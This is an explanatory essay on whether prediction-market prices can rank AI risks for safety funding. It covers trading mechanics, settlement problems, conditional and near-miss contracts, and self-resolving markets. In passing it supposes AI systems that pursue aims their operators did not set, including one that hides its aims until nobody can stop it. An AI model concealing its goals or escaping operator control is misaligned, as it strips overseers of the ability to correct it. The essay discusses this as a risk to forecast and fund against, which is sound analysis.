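# Prediction markets for ranking AI risks for funding, and when their prices are informative

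## How a prediction market turns trades into a probability

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so it trades between 0 and 100 cents. A price of 70 cents is usually read as a chance of roughly 70%, as IBTimes UK's *Prediction Markets Continue to Grow in Prominence With the US Midterms* explains. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) lists the economist Kenneth Arrow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock among the academics who have argued for such markets. The appeal is that traders have a financial incentive to be right.

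Foundations, government agencies and private donors that fund AI safety work have to decide which risks to address first, and prediction market prices seem to offer a ready-made ranking. Four kinds of risk come up most often. Biological misuse means using an AI system to help make a pathogen or a toxin. Cyberattack means that people use AI to break into computer systems, or that AI agents break in without anyone telling them to. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its operators did not set, and the operators cannot stop it. Economic or political harm includes mass unemployment, a financial crash, and the use of AI to rig elections or entrench a government.

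Experts disagree widely about how likely each of these risks is, and those who know most about a risk often want money to work on it. A biosecurity group applying for a grant has a reason to rate biological misuse high, and an AI company may have reasons to rate some risks low, so a grantmaker hears mostly from interested parties. In a prediction market, anyone who thinks a risk is overstated can bet against it and profit if they are right. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* cites a distinction drawn by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, between bettors, for whom the exchange Polymarket is a betting site, and everyone else, who can simply read the charts. A funder can read the charts without betting, but it then depends on bettors who have their own reasons to trade.

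### One trade, step by step

A hypothetical contract pays $1 if an AI-run cyberattack shuts down a national power grid before the end of next year. If no such attack has happened by that closing date, the contract pays nothing. Written rules define what counts as a qualifying attack. Resolution is traders' term for the decision on whether the event happened and who gets paid.

The exchange keeps an order book, a running list of the prices and quantities at which people are ready to trade. A trader can take the best price on the list immediately or add an offer and wait for someone to accept it. Every contract has a Yes side and a No side. If one person pays 5 cents for Yes and another pays 95 cents for No, whoever turns out to be right collects the combined $1. The exchange takes a fee and has no stake in the result.

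Suppose a Yes contract sells for 5 cents and a trader believes the chance of an attack is 8%. Her expected payout is 0.08 × $1, or 8 cents, so she expects to gain 3 cents per contract.

Suppose the order book has 1,000 contracts for sale at each of 5, 6, 7 and 8 cents. She buys the first thousand for $50 and expects a profit of $30 on them. The second thousand costs $60 for an expected profit of $20, and the third costs $70 for an expected profit of $10. At 8 cents she expects to make nothing, so she stops. She has spent $180, which she will most likely lose, and the cheapest offer is now 8 cents instead of 5.

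The price may not stay at 7, because a second trader who puts the chance at 4% will sell at that price. It settles when nobody with money left to trade thinks it is worth moving. The price is therefore a compromise among the traders' estimates, weighted by how much each is willing to stake. It doesn't include the estimate of a power grid expert who has no account.

Two people can produce a probability this way without an exchange. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt bet $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 that a crash would happen by the end of 2026. They defined a crash mostly by falls in the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. In effect, Remmelt paid $5,000 for contracts that would return $30,000, or 16.67 cents on the dollar. If both were betting for profit, Remmelt thought the chance of a crash was higher than one in six and Marcus thought it was lower. An exchange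 improves on this by letting many more people take either side of the bet.

### When the price equals the probability

The trader in the example pushed the price all the way to her own estimate. This depends on four assumptions: traders care only about expected profit, trading costs almost nothing, everyone trusts the settlement, and someone informed has money to trade. Without them, she might have stopped sooner.

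Many traders want something other than expected profit. Works in Progress divides market participants into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who trade on superior analysis. Savers have no reason to take part, because a prediction market pays out less than it takes in after fees. Gamblers want a quick thrill. In March 2024, bettors had put £5,190 on the winner of that summer's Wimbledon and £227,421 on a minor tennis match already in play. Other people buy contracts as insurance. Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, quotes a Houston energy broker who says that every trade his firm has arranged on Kalshi was a genuine hedge. A utility might sensibly pay 8 cents for cover against a grid attack that it thinks is only 5% likely. Noise traders are economists' term for people who trade for reasons unrelated to the event's true chance. An informed trader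 is someone whose knowledge or skill moves the price towards the eventual outcome.

Trading costs can stop traders from acting on what they believe. With a fee of one cent per contract, the trader above would have stopped once the price reached 7 cents. Money in a contract also can't be held in shares or a savings account, as Works in Progress points out, so a distant closing date raises the cost of trading. Another cost is the difference between the buying and selling prices. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* is a set of contracts on the stock-market debut of the AI company Anthropic. On November 4, 2026, a trader could buy Yes on a valuation between $2.00 and $2.25 trillion for 11.1 cents. Buying No cost 96.8 cents, which amounts to selling Yes at 3.2 cents. The page displayed 7%, about the midpoint. A trader who believed the probability was 4% or 10% would have expected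 to lose money at those prices, and so had no reason to correct the figure. A gap that wide hardly matters for a likely event, but it can be larger than the probability of a rare one.

Trust in settlement matters because traders are betting on the ruling as much as on the event. The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts* reports that one Kalshi employee enters the outcome, a second judges it independently, and an AI agent compares their answers with its own. The ruling can still depend on the contract's exact wording. Kalshi settled a contract on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" as No because the executive said "Warner Brothers". Polymarket leaves disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* says those voters changed sides several times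 over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, a question on which traders had bet more than $100 million.

A cancelled contract is worse for a funder, because it can drive away the traders who expected the event. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* reports that Kalshi took $54 million in bets on when Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would lose power in Iran. After air strikes killed him, the exchange said that it did not allow betting on death and refunded the wagers. If the trader in the grid contract believes there is an 8% chance of an attack, but a 50% chance that the exchange would cancel and refund after one, Yes is worth only about 4.2 cents to her. A price of 4 cents could then reflect either a low risk or doubt that the exchange would pay. This matters to an AI-risk funder because many of the events they care about would involve deaths.

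Informed traders may now be able to stake more money on Kalshi, which told its federal regulator in 2024 that it was replacing fixed position limits, such as $25,000 per member, with "accountability levels", thresholds at which an exchange can question a holding. But the best-informed people may have to stay out of AI contracts. One Kalshi contract is on whether a major AI company will pause research for safety reasons. Users of the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet can trade it through a page titled *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, which bars anyone who holds material non-public information. It also bars employees of the contract's "source agencies", which Kalshi's terms list as xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the *New York Times*. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* describes firms also scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information.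 There are good reasons for such bans, but Astral Codex Ten makes a reasonable case that insider trading, though unfair to other traders, should make prices more accurate.

### Exchanges, play money and platforms without trading

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges. Kalshi operates in the United States under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket uses cryptocurrency. It operated offshore for years and now also has an American arm.

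Manifold works like an exchange but uses play money, so traders who are right earn little beyond standing on the site. But users can open markets on questions that no commercial exchange would list. In 2025, the blog Bayesian Investor set up several Manifold markets, including one on whether the company that builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will prioritise corrigibility. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and a corrigible system is one that accepts correction from its operators. The markets cover questions close to those a safety funder would ask. The blog post about them is largely a request for people to trade.

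On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them. A forecaster's wealth therefore doesn't affect the result, and nobody can make money by correcting a figure that looks wrong. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21% on July 26, 2026, with 820 forecasters. A trading market can also use Metaculus to decide how it resolves. Mantic's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* reproduces a Manifold market that stood at 12% in May 2025 and whose rules adopted Metaculus' resolution of the same question.

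### How much of the trading concerns AI

DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Volume* puts trading on Kalshi, a real-money exchange, at $114.8 billion between October 20 and November 18, 2026, or 76% of all prediction-market volume. That total includes all contracts at their $1 face value, even those that sold for 2 cents. Traders paid $25.4 billion for them.

The difference can be extreme for parlays, bets that pay only if several outcomes all come true. Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*, reports that on one day in September, long-shot parlays made up 38% of $3.01 billion in volume, though bettors staked only $4.1 million on them. The average price works out to little more than a third of a cent. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, attributes about $68 billion of Kalshi's roughly $142 billion in third-quarter volume to parlays.

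Most of this trading is on sports. Chernikova reports that sports contracts and parlays made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, while finance and economics made up less than 1%. Lower figures for sports usually leave out parlays. The Event Horizon's *Is sports now only 70 percent of Kalshi volume* found that single sports events made up 61% of volume in the month to May 12, and parlays another 26%. Polymarket is more varied. Pew Research Center found that politics made up 32% of its volume in data to April 2026, compared with 4% of Kalshi's. Elections can still draw large sums, and Radde's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) counts $2.7 billion on this year's American races across the two exchanges.

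AI markets are small by comparison. DeFi Rate's *New Report*, from early 2026, puts trading in all technology and science contracts on both exchanges at $123 million a month, at a time when total monthly trading had passed $20 billion. Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a tracker of Polymarket, showed $2.29 million in volume and about 6,250 traders under its AI tag on April 27. Orrery's *AI prediction markets* ranked AI contracts by the previous day's trading on April 25. The top entry, with $4.8 million, was a basketball game between the Pistons and the Magic that had evidently been misfiled. The most traded contract about AI, on whether OpenAI would have the best model at the end of April, had $307,100.

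News outlets quote prices even from small markets. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) told investors that the figure carried weight because it reflected "actual dollars at risk", but did not say how many. The contracts below all close after November 2026.

| Contract | Price of Yes | Volume | Date read | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A major AI company pauses research for safety reasons before 2027 | 13¢ | — | June 8, 2026 | Solflare |
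| OpenAI achieves AGI before 2028; before 2030 | 23¢; 40¢ | $507,250 | January 2026 | Solflare |
| OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI before 2027 | 16¢ | — | April 27, 2026 | Struct |
| Best AI at the end of 2026: Gemini; Grok | 51¢; 24¢ | $508,690 | January 2026 | Solflare |
| AI bubble bursts by the end of 2026 | 6¢ | — | October 10, 2026 | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Anthropic's IPO valuation is $1.50–1.75 trillion | 65.5¢ | $319,365 (all ranges) | November 4, 2026 | Polymarket |

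The bubble contract is the closest match to one of the four risks, since it covers a narrow kind of economic harm. The pause contract concerns a response to danger, and Kalshi's terms for it are broad, covering a pause in work on "any model" or in "any other AI research". No contract in the table pays out on an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack or an AI system that has escaped its operators' control.

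Law is part of the reason. Works in Progress lists terrorism, war and unlawful activity among the subjects that American rules bar from regulated exchanges, and the deliberate release of a pathogen would normally fall under at least one of them. Traders' preferences probably matter as much. In January 2026, a contract on which AI model would top the rankings that month had drawn $1.12 million, according to Solflare's list, more than twice the total for contracts on when OpenAI might reach AGI.

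## From the price of a risk to its place in the funding order

If the missing contracts existed and their prices were accurate, a funder could rank AI risks by likelihood. That ranking wouldn't be enough to decide where to send the money, because a likely event may do little harm, and some risks barely shrink however much anyone spends on them.

### What the next dollar buys

The marginal value of funding is the expected harm that the next dollar prevents. For a single risk:

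marginal value = probability × harm × proportional reduction in the risk per dollar

The reduction is the share of the risk that an extra dollar removes. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical risks, with money in millions of dollars.

| Risk | Probability | Harm (millions of deaths) | Reduction per $1m | Deaths prevented per $1m (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0002 |
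| B | 2% | 50 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| C | 5% | 20 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

For A, the calculation is 0.20 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.0002 million, or 200 deaths prevented. The order by price is A, C, B, but the order by deaths prevented per dollar is B, C, A, and $1 million spent on B prevents 25 times as many deaths as $1 million spent on A. Multiplying price by harm wouldn't have separated B from C, because both have an expected toll of one million deaths. B ranks above C only because the same money reduces its expected toll by more.

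Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated how much a funder loses by ignoring cost. Simple scores such as probability × impact sometimes achieved only 60% of the risk reduction possible with the same budget. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the smallest budgets. The simulated risks were independent of each other, which favours the simple scores, so those scores could do worse on real risks. In 1990, according to Resources' *Comparative Risk and the States*, science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency similarly told the agency to aim its efforts at the greatest opportunities for risk reduction.

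### What a market can supply

Market prices can provide the probability of a catastrophe and help estimate its harm. Contracts that pay at rising death tolls would show how severe traders expect a catastrophe to be. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), forecasters similarly estimate the probability that an AI catastrophe would reduce the human population by 95% or more, and in 2025 their estimate was 30%. But the funder still has to decide how many deaths are as bad as a permanent dictatorship, which is a value judgement.

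The reduction in risk per dollar is the hardest quantity to get from a market. A funder could in principle estimate it from contracts that are void unless a particular grant is made. Otherwise it has to come from trials, costings and expert judgement. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that participants were also asked how safeguards would change the risk. A funder would still need to know what those safeguards cost.

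When no such forecast exists, a rule of thumb can help. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts from a baseline where doubling the resources spent on a problem solves an expected 10% of it, and argues that most problems worth considering are within a factor of ten of that. The reduction per dollar then depends heavily on current spending. If the world spends $20 million on risk B, another $20 million removes about 10% of it, or 0.5% per $1 million, which is the figure in the table. The figures for A and C fit current spending of $100 million and $50 million. The rule also implies that the funding order changes as spending grows. Once spending on B reaches $50 million, the next million removes only about 0.2% of the risk, and B is roughly level with C.

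The rule can fail badly in fields with very little money. One commenter on the post points out that raising funding from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing towards a COVID vaccine for billions of people. Another looked into funding adaptation to extreme heat and couldn't find any organisations to give to.

Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), an older analysis that he published this July, estimates the cost of cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points through technical AI safety research. The estimate runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, a range of almost 700-fold. It rests on guesses about the size of the field and how much good it has done, and SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, suspects that several of those guesses are inaccurate. A funder this uncertain about what its money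 can do gains little from learning that a risk's probability is 4% rather than 6%.

### Proposals to rank risks by price

People have still proposed ranking risks by price, most simply by opening markets on catastrophes and preparing first for those with the highest prices. The contracts would cover severe but survivable events, since nobody could collect on extinction. Supporters argue that relative prices would be useful even if the absolute prices were wrong. That's reasonable if one catastrophe looks a thousand times as likely as another, but in the table A is ten times as likely as B and still ranks last.

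Sempere, who runs Sentinel, a group that watches for large-scale catastrophes, imagines a more ambitious version in *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* (2026), with 100 questions about AI on Polymarket and $1 million of liquidity for each. Liquidity is the amount people can trade before the price moves much. He thinks both AI sceptics and enthusiasts would correct themselves faster with money at stake, but he doubts this is the most efficient way to spend $100 million and would rather support particular forecasting organisations. Some questions would measure absolute risk, and others would be conditional, so that people could compare sources of risk without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is overall.

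He also suggests using forecasts as triggers. A funder might promise $100 million for the aftermath of an AI-enabled cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage, and release the money early if a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. This seems a better use of a price than ranking risks, because the funder can work out beforehand how much the money would achieve and use the price only to decide when to spend it.

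The shortage of such questions on the exchanges may be hard to fix. Astral Codex Ten lists big questions that Polymarket and Kalshi may be missing, including whether AI will be misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with people's. It notes that some of these questions are long-term, conditional or hard to resolve.

### Given a catastrophe, which cause?

Sempere's conditional questions could take the form "If an AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2035, what will its cause be?" The exchange lists one contract per cause. If no catastrophe happens by the deadline, it refunds every trade. If one does, the contract on its cause pays $1 and the others pay nothing, so the prices should add up to about $1.

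Say an optimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 at 1% and a pessimist puts it at 20%. They agree that if one happens, there is a 50% chance that the cause is biological misuse, a 30% chance that it is loss of control and a 20% chance that it is a cyberattack. On an ordinary contract for a biological catastrophe, the optimist would pay up to 0.5 cents and the pessimist up to 10 cents, and the price would depend on which of them had more money. On the conditional contract, both would pay up to 50 cents.

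The funder then adds its own estimates of harm and reduction:

| Cause | Conditional price | Harm (millions of deaths) | Reduction per $1m | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 50¢ | 10 | 0.2% | 0.010 |
| Loss of control | 30¢ | 40 | 0.1% | 0.012 |
| Cyberattack | 20¢ | 5 | 0.5% | 0.005 |

Loss of control ranks first, even though biological misuse has the higher price. To get the deaths prevented per $1 million, the funder multiplies each product by the overall chance of a catastrophe. The optimist and the pessimist disagree about that chance, but each uses the same figure in every row, so they get the same order. The chance still matters when deciding whether to fund AI safety at all, since $1 million spent on loss of control prevents 2,400 deaths by the pessimist's estimate and 120 by the optimist's.

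Real disagreements may not cancel out this way. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert attributes about 67% of global catastrophic risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, but roughly 30% if it is slow. People who disagree about the speed of progress might well also disagree about the split between misuse and loss of control. Traders also have little to gain from correcting a conditional price. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, a trader who finds a contract 10 cents too cheap expects to make a tenth of a cent, and may have to wait until 2035 to get it.

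Versions of the question exist on sites without real-money trading. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure. In 2025, 410 forecasters together put the probability at 28%, with a displayed range of 13% to 54%, so making the question conditional hadn't produced much agreement. *AI Doom Markets*, by IhorKendiukhov, describes a Manifold market on how AI would kill everyone, if it did. The leading answer was a slow monopolisation of resources, and the second was an engineered pandemic. A commenter called such markets polls weighted by play money, because traders can't benefit from being right.

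### Events that belong to two categories

In the Manifold market *If AGI turns out to be a disaster*, 12 traders put misaligned goals at 21%, use by bad actors at 18% and loss of control at 14%. An AI with misaligned goals that nobody can stop fits both the first and third options. If those two were combined, they would reach 35%, almost twice the figure for bad actors. If misaligned goals were instead split into two equal options, bad actors would rank first. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the risks were divided into options.

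The same problem affects the broader distinction between misuse and loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) draws this distinction, but one of its examples, a rogue AI that develops biological weapons for nefarious actors, fits both categories. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* offered Manifold markets on deaths from AI and relayed a question about whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen. The reply was that there was no "fleshed-out taxonomy yet". A commenter on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* raised a similar case.

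Suppose there is a 6% chance of a catastrophe involving misuse and a 6% chance of one involving loss of control, and each figure includes a 2% chance of a catastrophe involving both. The total risk is 10%, because adding the two figures counts the overlap twice. The Manifold market pays out on the "primary cause". If traders expect judges to call every mixed case misuse, misuse trades at 6% and loss of control at 4%. If they expect the opposite ruling, the order reverses, even though their estimates of the risks are the same.

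Separate contracts on misuse alone (4%), loss of control alone (4%) and both together (2%) would avoid this. They would also help a funder value grants by what they prevent. A project that makes pathogens harder to build could help whether a terrorist or a rogue AI makes the attempt, so its value shouldn't depend on which category a judge chooses.

Expert surveys have the same difficulty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The 272 participants judged all 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, even with pragmatic mitigations, and five of them more than 10% likely. Those minimums add up to 145%, so a funder can't treat the figures as shares of a total. Either the categories overlap or the experts expect more than one catastrophe.

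Funding the top-ranked grants can produce a poor set even when each grant is ranked correctly. Cox (2009) shows in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that working down a priority list fails to maximise the benefit when the results of different projects are uncertain but correlated. If the top two grants both depend on AI companies cooperating, both will probably fail if the companies refuse. A funder that wants to avoid losing both might do better to fund the first and third, provided the third doesn't depend on the companies' cooperation.

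### How bad the event has to be

Prices also can't be compared unless the contracts use the same threshold for harm. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* also counts incidents that kill 100 people, so the crash of an airliner piloted by AI could qualify. *Probability of AI caused disaster* cites a Manifold price of 32% for a disaster before 2030 with at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Low thresholds favour risks that produce frequent, smaller events. On *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?*, which has a threshold of 100,000 deaths, one trader said a moderate disease outbreak could easily reach it.

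The effect shows up in the Metaculus forecasts that *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* collected in September 2023. The probability of a fall of at least 10% in the human population by 2100 was 6.16% for AI, 2.86% for nuclear war and 1.52% for engineered pathogens. For a fall of at least 95%, it was 3.39% for AI, 0.07% for pathogens and 0.06% for nuclear war. Nuclear war and pathogens swap places, though a gap of 0.01 points is too small to take seriously. AI's lead changes much more, from about twice the figure for nuclear war to more than 50 times.

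One remedy is to use the same series of thresholds for every risk. Suppose the price is 5% for at least 1 million deaths, 1% for at least 10 million and 0.2% for at least 100 million. If we count each band at its minimum, the expected toll is 40,000 + 80,000 + 200,000, or 320,000 deaths. More than half of that comes from the 0.2% contract, and prices that low are the easiest to get badly wrong. Prices in a series can also contradict one another. *Probability of AI caused disaster* found two Manifold markets, each with fewer than 15 traders, that put the chance of at least 10,000 deaths from AI at 56% and the chance of at least 1,000 at 55%, although the higher toll can't be more likely than the lower one.

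### Ranking for attention

A funder also has to decide which risks its staff should investigate first, and that order can differ from the order for grants. For risk C, $1 million removes 0.2% of the risk on average. That average could come from a 20% chance that the available projects remove 1% of the risk and an 80% chance that they do nothing. A $100,000 study could show which is true.

Ignoring diminishing returns, a funder with $10 million and no study puts it all into B and prevents 50,000 deaths. With the study, there is a 20% chance that the funder switches to C and prevents 100,000. This raises the expected total by 10,000, to 60,000, whereas spending the study's $100,000 on B would have prevented 500 deaths. C is therefore the first priority for research, although B remains the better use of the $10 million until the results are in.

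Prices are easier to justify as a way to decide which risks to investigate. If a contract on AI-run cyberattacks jumps from 1% to 4% in a week, a funder can have someone look into it, and a false alarm wastes only a few days of work. But funders will get no such signal about a danger that nobody has written a contract for. Sempere warns against relying too much on a named list of threats, partly because an attacker who finds strong defenses against biological weapons may choose something else. He suggests also funding rapid response teams that can deal with emergencies nobody has seen before.

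## Writing contracts on AI catastrophes that can be settled and paid

Nobody can collect on a contract that pays out after human extinction. A trader who is certain that AI will kill everyone next year has no reason to buy Yes at any price, and sceptics can sell Yes knowing they will never have to pay. The price should therefore stay close to zero, whatever traders believe.

Catastrophes that leave survivors cause a milder version of the same problem. The exchange may have lost its records or its bank, and a dollar may buy much less than before. Suppose a trader believes there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, a 50% chance that the exchange would still pay after one, and that a dollar would then buy only what 40 cents buys today. She would pay at most about 2 cents for Yes (0.10 × 0.50 × $0.40), which a funder would read as a probability of 2%.

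This discount can change the ranking because it differs between risks. A large cyberattack might shut down the banks' computers, while a pandemic probably wouldn't. Suppose traders think such an attack has an 8% chance of happening, and that the contract would then have a 50% chance of being paid. They give a pandemic a 5% chance, and its contract a 90% chance of being paid. They would pay up to 4 cents for the cyberattack contract and 4.5 cents for the pandemic contract, even though they think the cyberattack is more likely.

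### Tickets to a refuge

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested betting with refuge tickets, which would keep their value in a disaster because each gives its holder a place in a shelter. Someone who thinks the market price understates the risk can buy tickets now and sell them at a profit if other people become more worried, even if no disaster happens.

The price of a ticket depends on the probability of disaster, but also on whether the buyer expects the refuge to honour the ticket and keep her alive, and on how much she values a place in it. If she values a place in a working refuge at $1 million, a price of $5,000 could reflect a 1% chance of disaster and a 50% chance that the refuge works, or equally a 2% chance of disaster and a 25% chance that it works.

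Shelter tickets are particularly poor for comparing AI risks with one another. A sealed shelter might protect people from a pathogen, but it would protect them much less from a hostile AI system with years to look for them. Separating the risks would also require tickets valid only for a particular cause, and someone at the door would have to decide what had caused the disaster while it was still going on.

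The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses Hanson's idea in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*. He thinks traders could work out some of these effects, for instance by watching how ticket prices change when people make markets more resilient. His main objection is that the market does little to correct people who underestimate the danger. People who bet on disaster too often gradually lose their money, while those who bet against it too often lose nothing until the disaster happens, and perhaps not even then if the refuges turn ticket holders away. The objection applies to any contract on a catastrophe that has never happened.

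### Paying the pessimist first

Another solution is to pay in advance the person who expects the catastrophe, and have them repay the money if the world survives. Greg Colbourn and Vasco Grilo made a bet like this in 2024. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of ending in doom. Grilo put the annual risk of human extinction at about one in ten million. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 plus inflation.

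If we ignore what either of them could earn on the money in the meantime, Colbourn comes out ahead on average if the chance of extinction is above 50%. That threshold isn't a price for the risk, because Grilo thought extinction was extremely unlikely and his decision depended almost entirely on whether Colbourn would pay. He expected €10,000 in shares to grow to about €12,000 after inflation over the same period, so he needed at least a 60% chance of full repayment.

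The bet is therefore close to a personal loan. One critic argued that Colbourn should have borrowed the money instead, since a lender can't collect after extinction either. At 10% interest, repaying a €10,000 loan at the end of 2027 would cost about €14,200. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was small and irregular. He also wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the risk. These are sensible reasons for him to accept worse odds, but they make the odds less useful as a measure of probability.

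Larger bets need security, which is hard to arrange. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000, but he had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. He could have put the full repayment in escrow with a third party, but locking up €20,000 to receive €10,000 would leave him with less to spend before the catastrophe he expects. Such bets work best between people who trust each other, which rules out most traders on an exchange.

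Even a perfectly secured version of this bet couldn't rank AI risks. Colbourn owes the money if he or his heirs survive, so the bet covers extinction by asteroid as well as by AI. A separate bet on each cause wouldn't help, because the pessimist would repay all of them if humanity survived and none if it didn't.

### Near misses and other proxy events

Armstrong prefers markets in near misses, which are events that resemble a catastrophe but that traders survive. His examples include a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, and accidents in biotechnology. For AI, a near miss might be an agent that breaks into a company's network or a failed attempt to make a pathogen with a chatbot's help. These are proxy events, smaller or earlier than the catastrophe, that a contract can pay on in its place. They happen often enough that traders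 who underestimate the risk lose money as regularly as those who overestimate it.

The price of a near miss gives the funder only part of what it needs:

probability of catastrophe = probability of a near miss × chance that the near miss escalates

In this hypothetical example, the near-miss prices are accurate and every catastrophe starts as a near miss.

| Risk | Price of a near miss | Chance that it escalates | Probability of catastrophe |
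|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 60¢ | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Loss of control | 30¢ | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Biological misuse | 5¢ | 4% | 0.20% |

Ranking the three risks by the price of a near miss reverses their correct order. A near miss is 12 times as likely for cyberattacks as for biological misuse, but a biological near miss is 40 times as likely to escalate. Near-miss prices rank two risks correctly if their near misses are equally likely to escalate, or if the difference in how likely the near misses are outweighs the difference in how likely they are to escalate. If biological near misses were only five times as likely to escalate as cyber ones, cyberattacks would rightly rank above biological misuse.

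A proxy is more reliable for following one risk over time. If 4% of biological near misses escalate both this year and next, a price that rises from 5 to 10 cents means the risk has doubled. But the escalation rate can fall as people learn from near misses. If an attempted attack leads every DNA synthesis company to screen its orders, the next attempt could be less likely to succeed, and 4% would then be too high.

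The formula also misses catastrophes that happen without a near miss first. An AI system that hides its aims until nobody can stop it might cause no earlier incident for traders to bet on. If a catastrophe of this kind had a 1% chance of happening, the total probability of a loss-of-control catastrophe would be about 1.15%, well above the other two risks, but the near-miss contract would still trade at 30 cents.

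Markets could supply some of the escalation figures. One contract might cover a biological incident that kills at least ten people. A second might cover whether the toll reaches 100, and a third whether it reaches 1,000, with each void unless the previous one pays. Prices of 5, 20 and 20 cents on $1 contracts would imply a 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.2%, chance of at least 1,000 deaths. But traders would still have no experience of the largest steps, and they probably couldn't infer much about the step from a million to ten million deaths from the step from 100 to 1,000.

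### Scoring traders against a later forecast

A market can also pay traders without waiting for any event. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes scoring traders against the market's final forecast. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the previous forecasts and enter a probability. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and the market scores everyone else against the final forecast.

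If the previous forecast was p, the trader enters q and the final forecast is r, then:

score = r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose the forecast for an AI catastrophe stands at 10% and a trader raises it to 20%. If the market closes at 25%, she scores 0.25 × ln(2) + 0.75 × ln(0.8/0.9), which is about 0.085. At $100 a point, she earns $8.50. If the market closes at 10%, she loses about $3.70. She makes money if the closing forecast is above roughly 14.5%. An ordinary market could use the same formula, replacing the closing forecast with 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

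The final forecast can substitute for the truth because the last trader has seen everyone else's forecast and has her own information. If the earlier traders were honest, the last trader knows more than any of them did. An honest trader also has no reason to expect the final forecast to be higher or lower than her own. If she thought better-informed people would settle on a higher figure, she would have reason to raise her estimate now.

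The rule gives traders two reasons to be dishonest, and Srinivasan and colleagues deal with both. If the last trader can see an earlier trader's forecast, the earlier trader may exaggerate it, because the score is higher when two people agree on a confident forecast than on an uncertain one. If the last trader can't see it, the earlier trader may instead shift it towards what everyone believed at the start. Both incentives weaken as the last trader gains more independent information, because one person's forecast then has less influence on the result.

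Their bound on this influence allows a rough calculation. Suppose each trader has one independent clue that points the right way 72% of the time. If the last trader has 38 clues that an earlier trader hasn't seen, the earlier trader's best prediction of the final forecast is within one percentage point of her honest estimate. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the last trader needs 149 unseen clues to guarantee that the two are this close. The Manifold market on the causes of an AGI disaster had only 12 traders.

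The market also needs to stay open long enough for those clues to arrive. With a 1% chance of closing after each forecast, a trader has about a 68% chance of seeing at least 38 more forecasts. If it closes sooner, she gets the flat fee however careful she was.

The proof that honesty pays rests on five assumptions:

- Traders are rational, care only about their expected score, and know this about one another.
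- They start from the same prior, the set of probabilities they would hold before seeing any private evidence.
- Different evidence leads to different forecasts, so each trader can work out what the others know.
- Their evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed, so they don't share the same errors.
- Every trader knows something useful, but no single piece of evidence is overwhelming.

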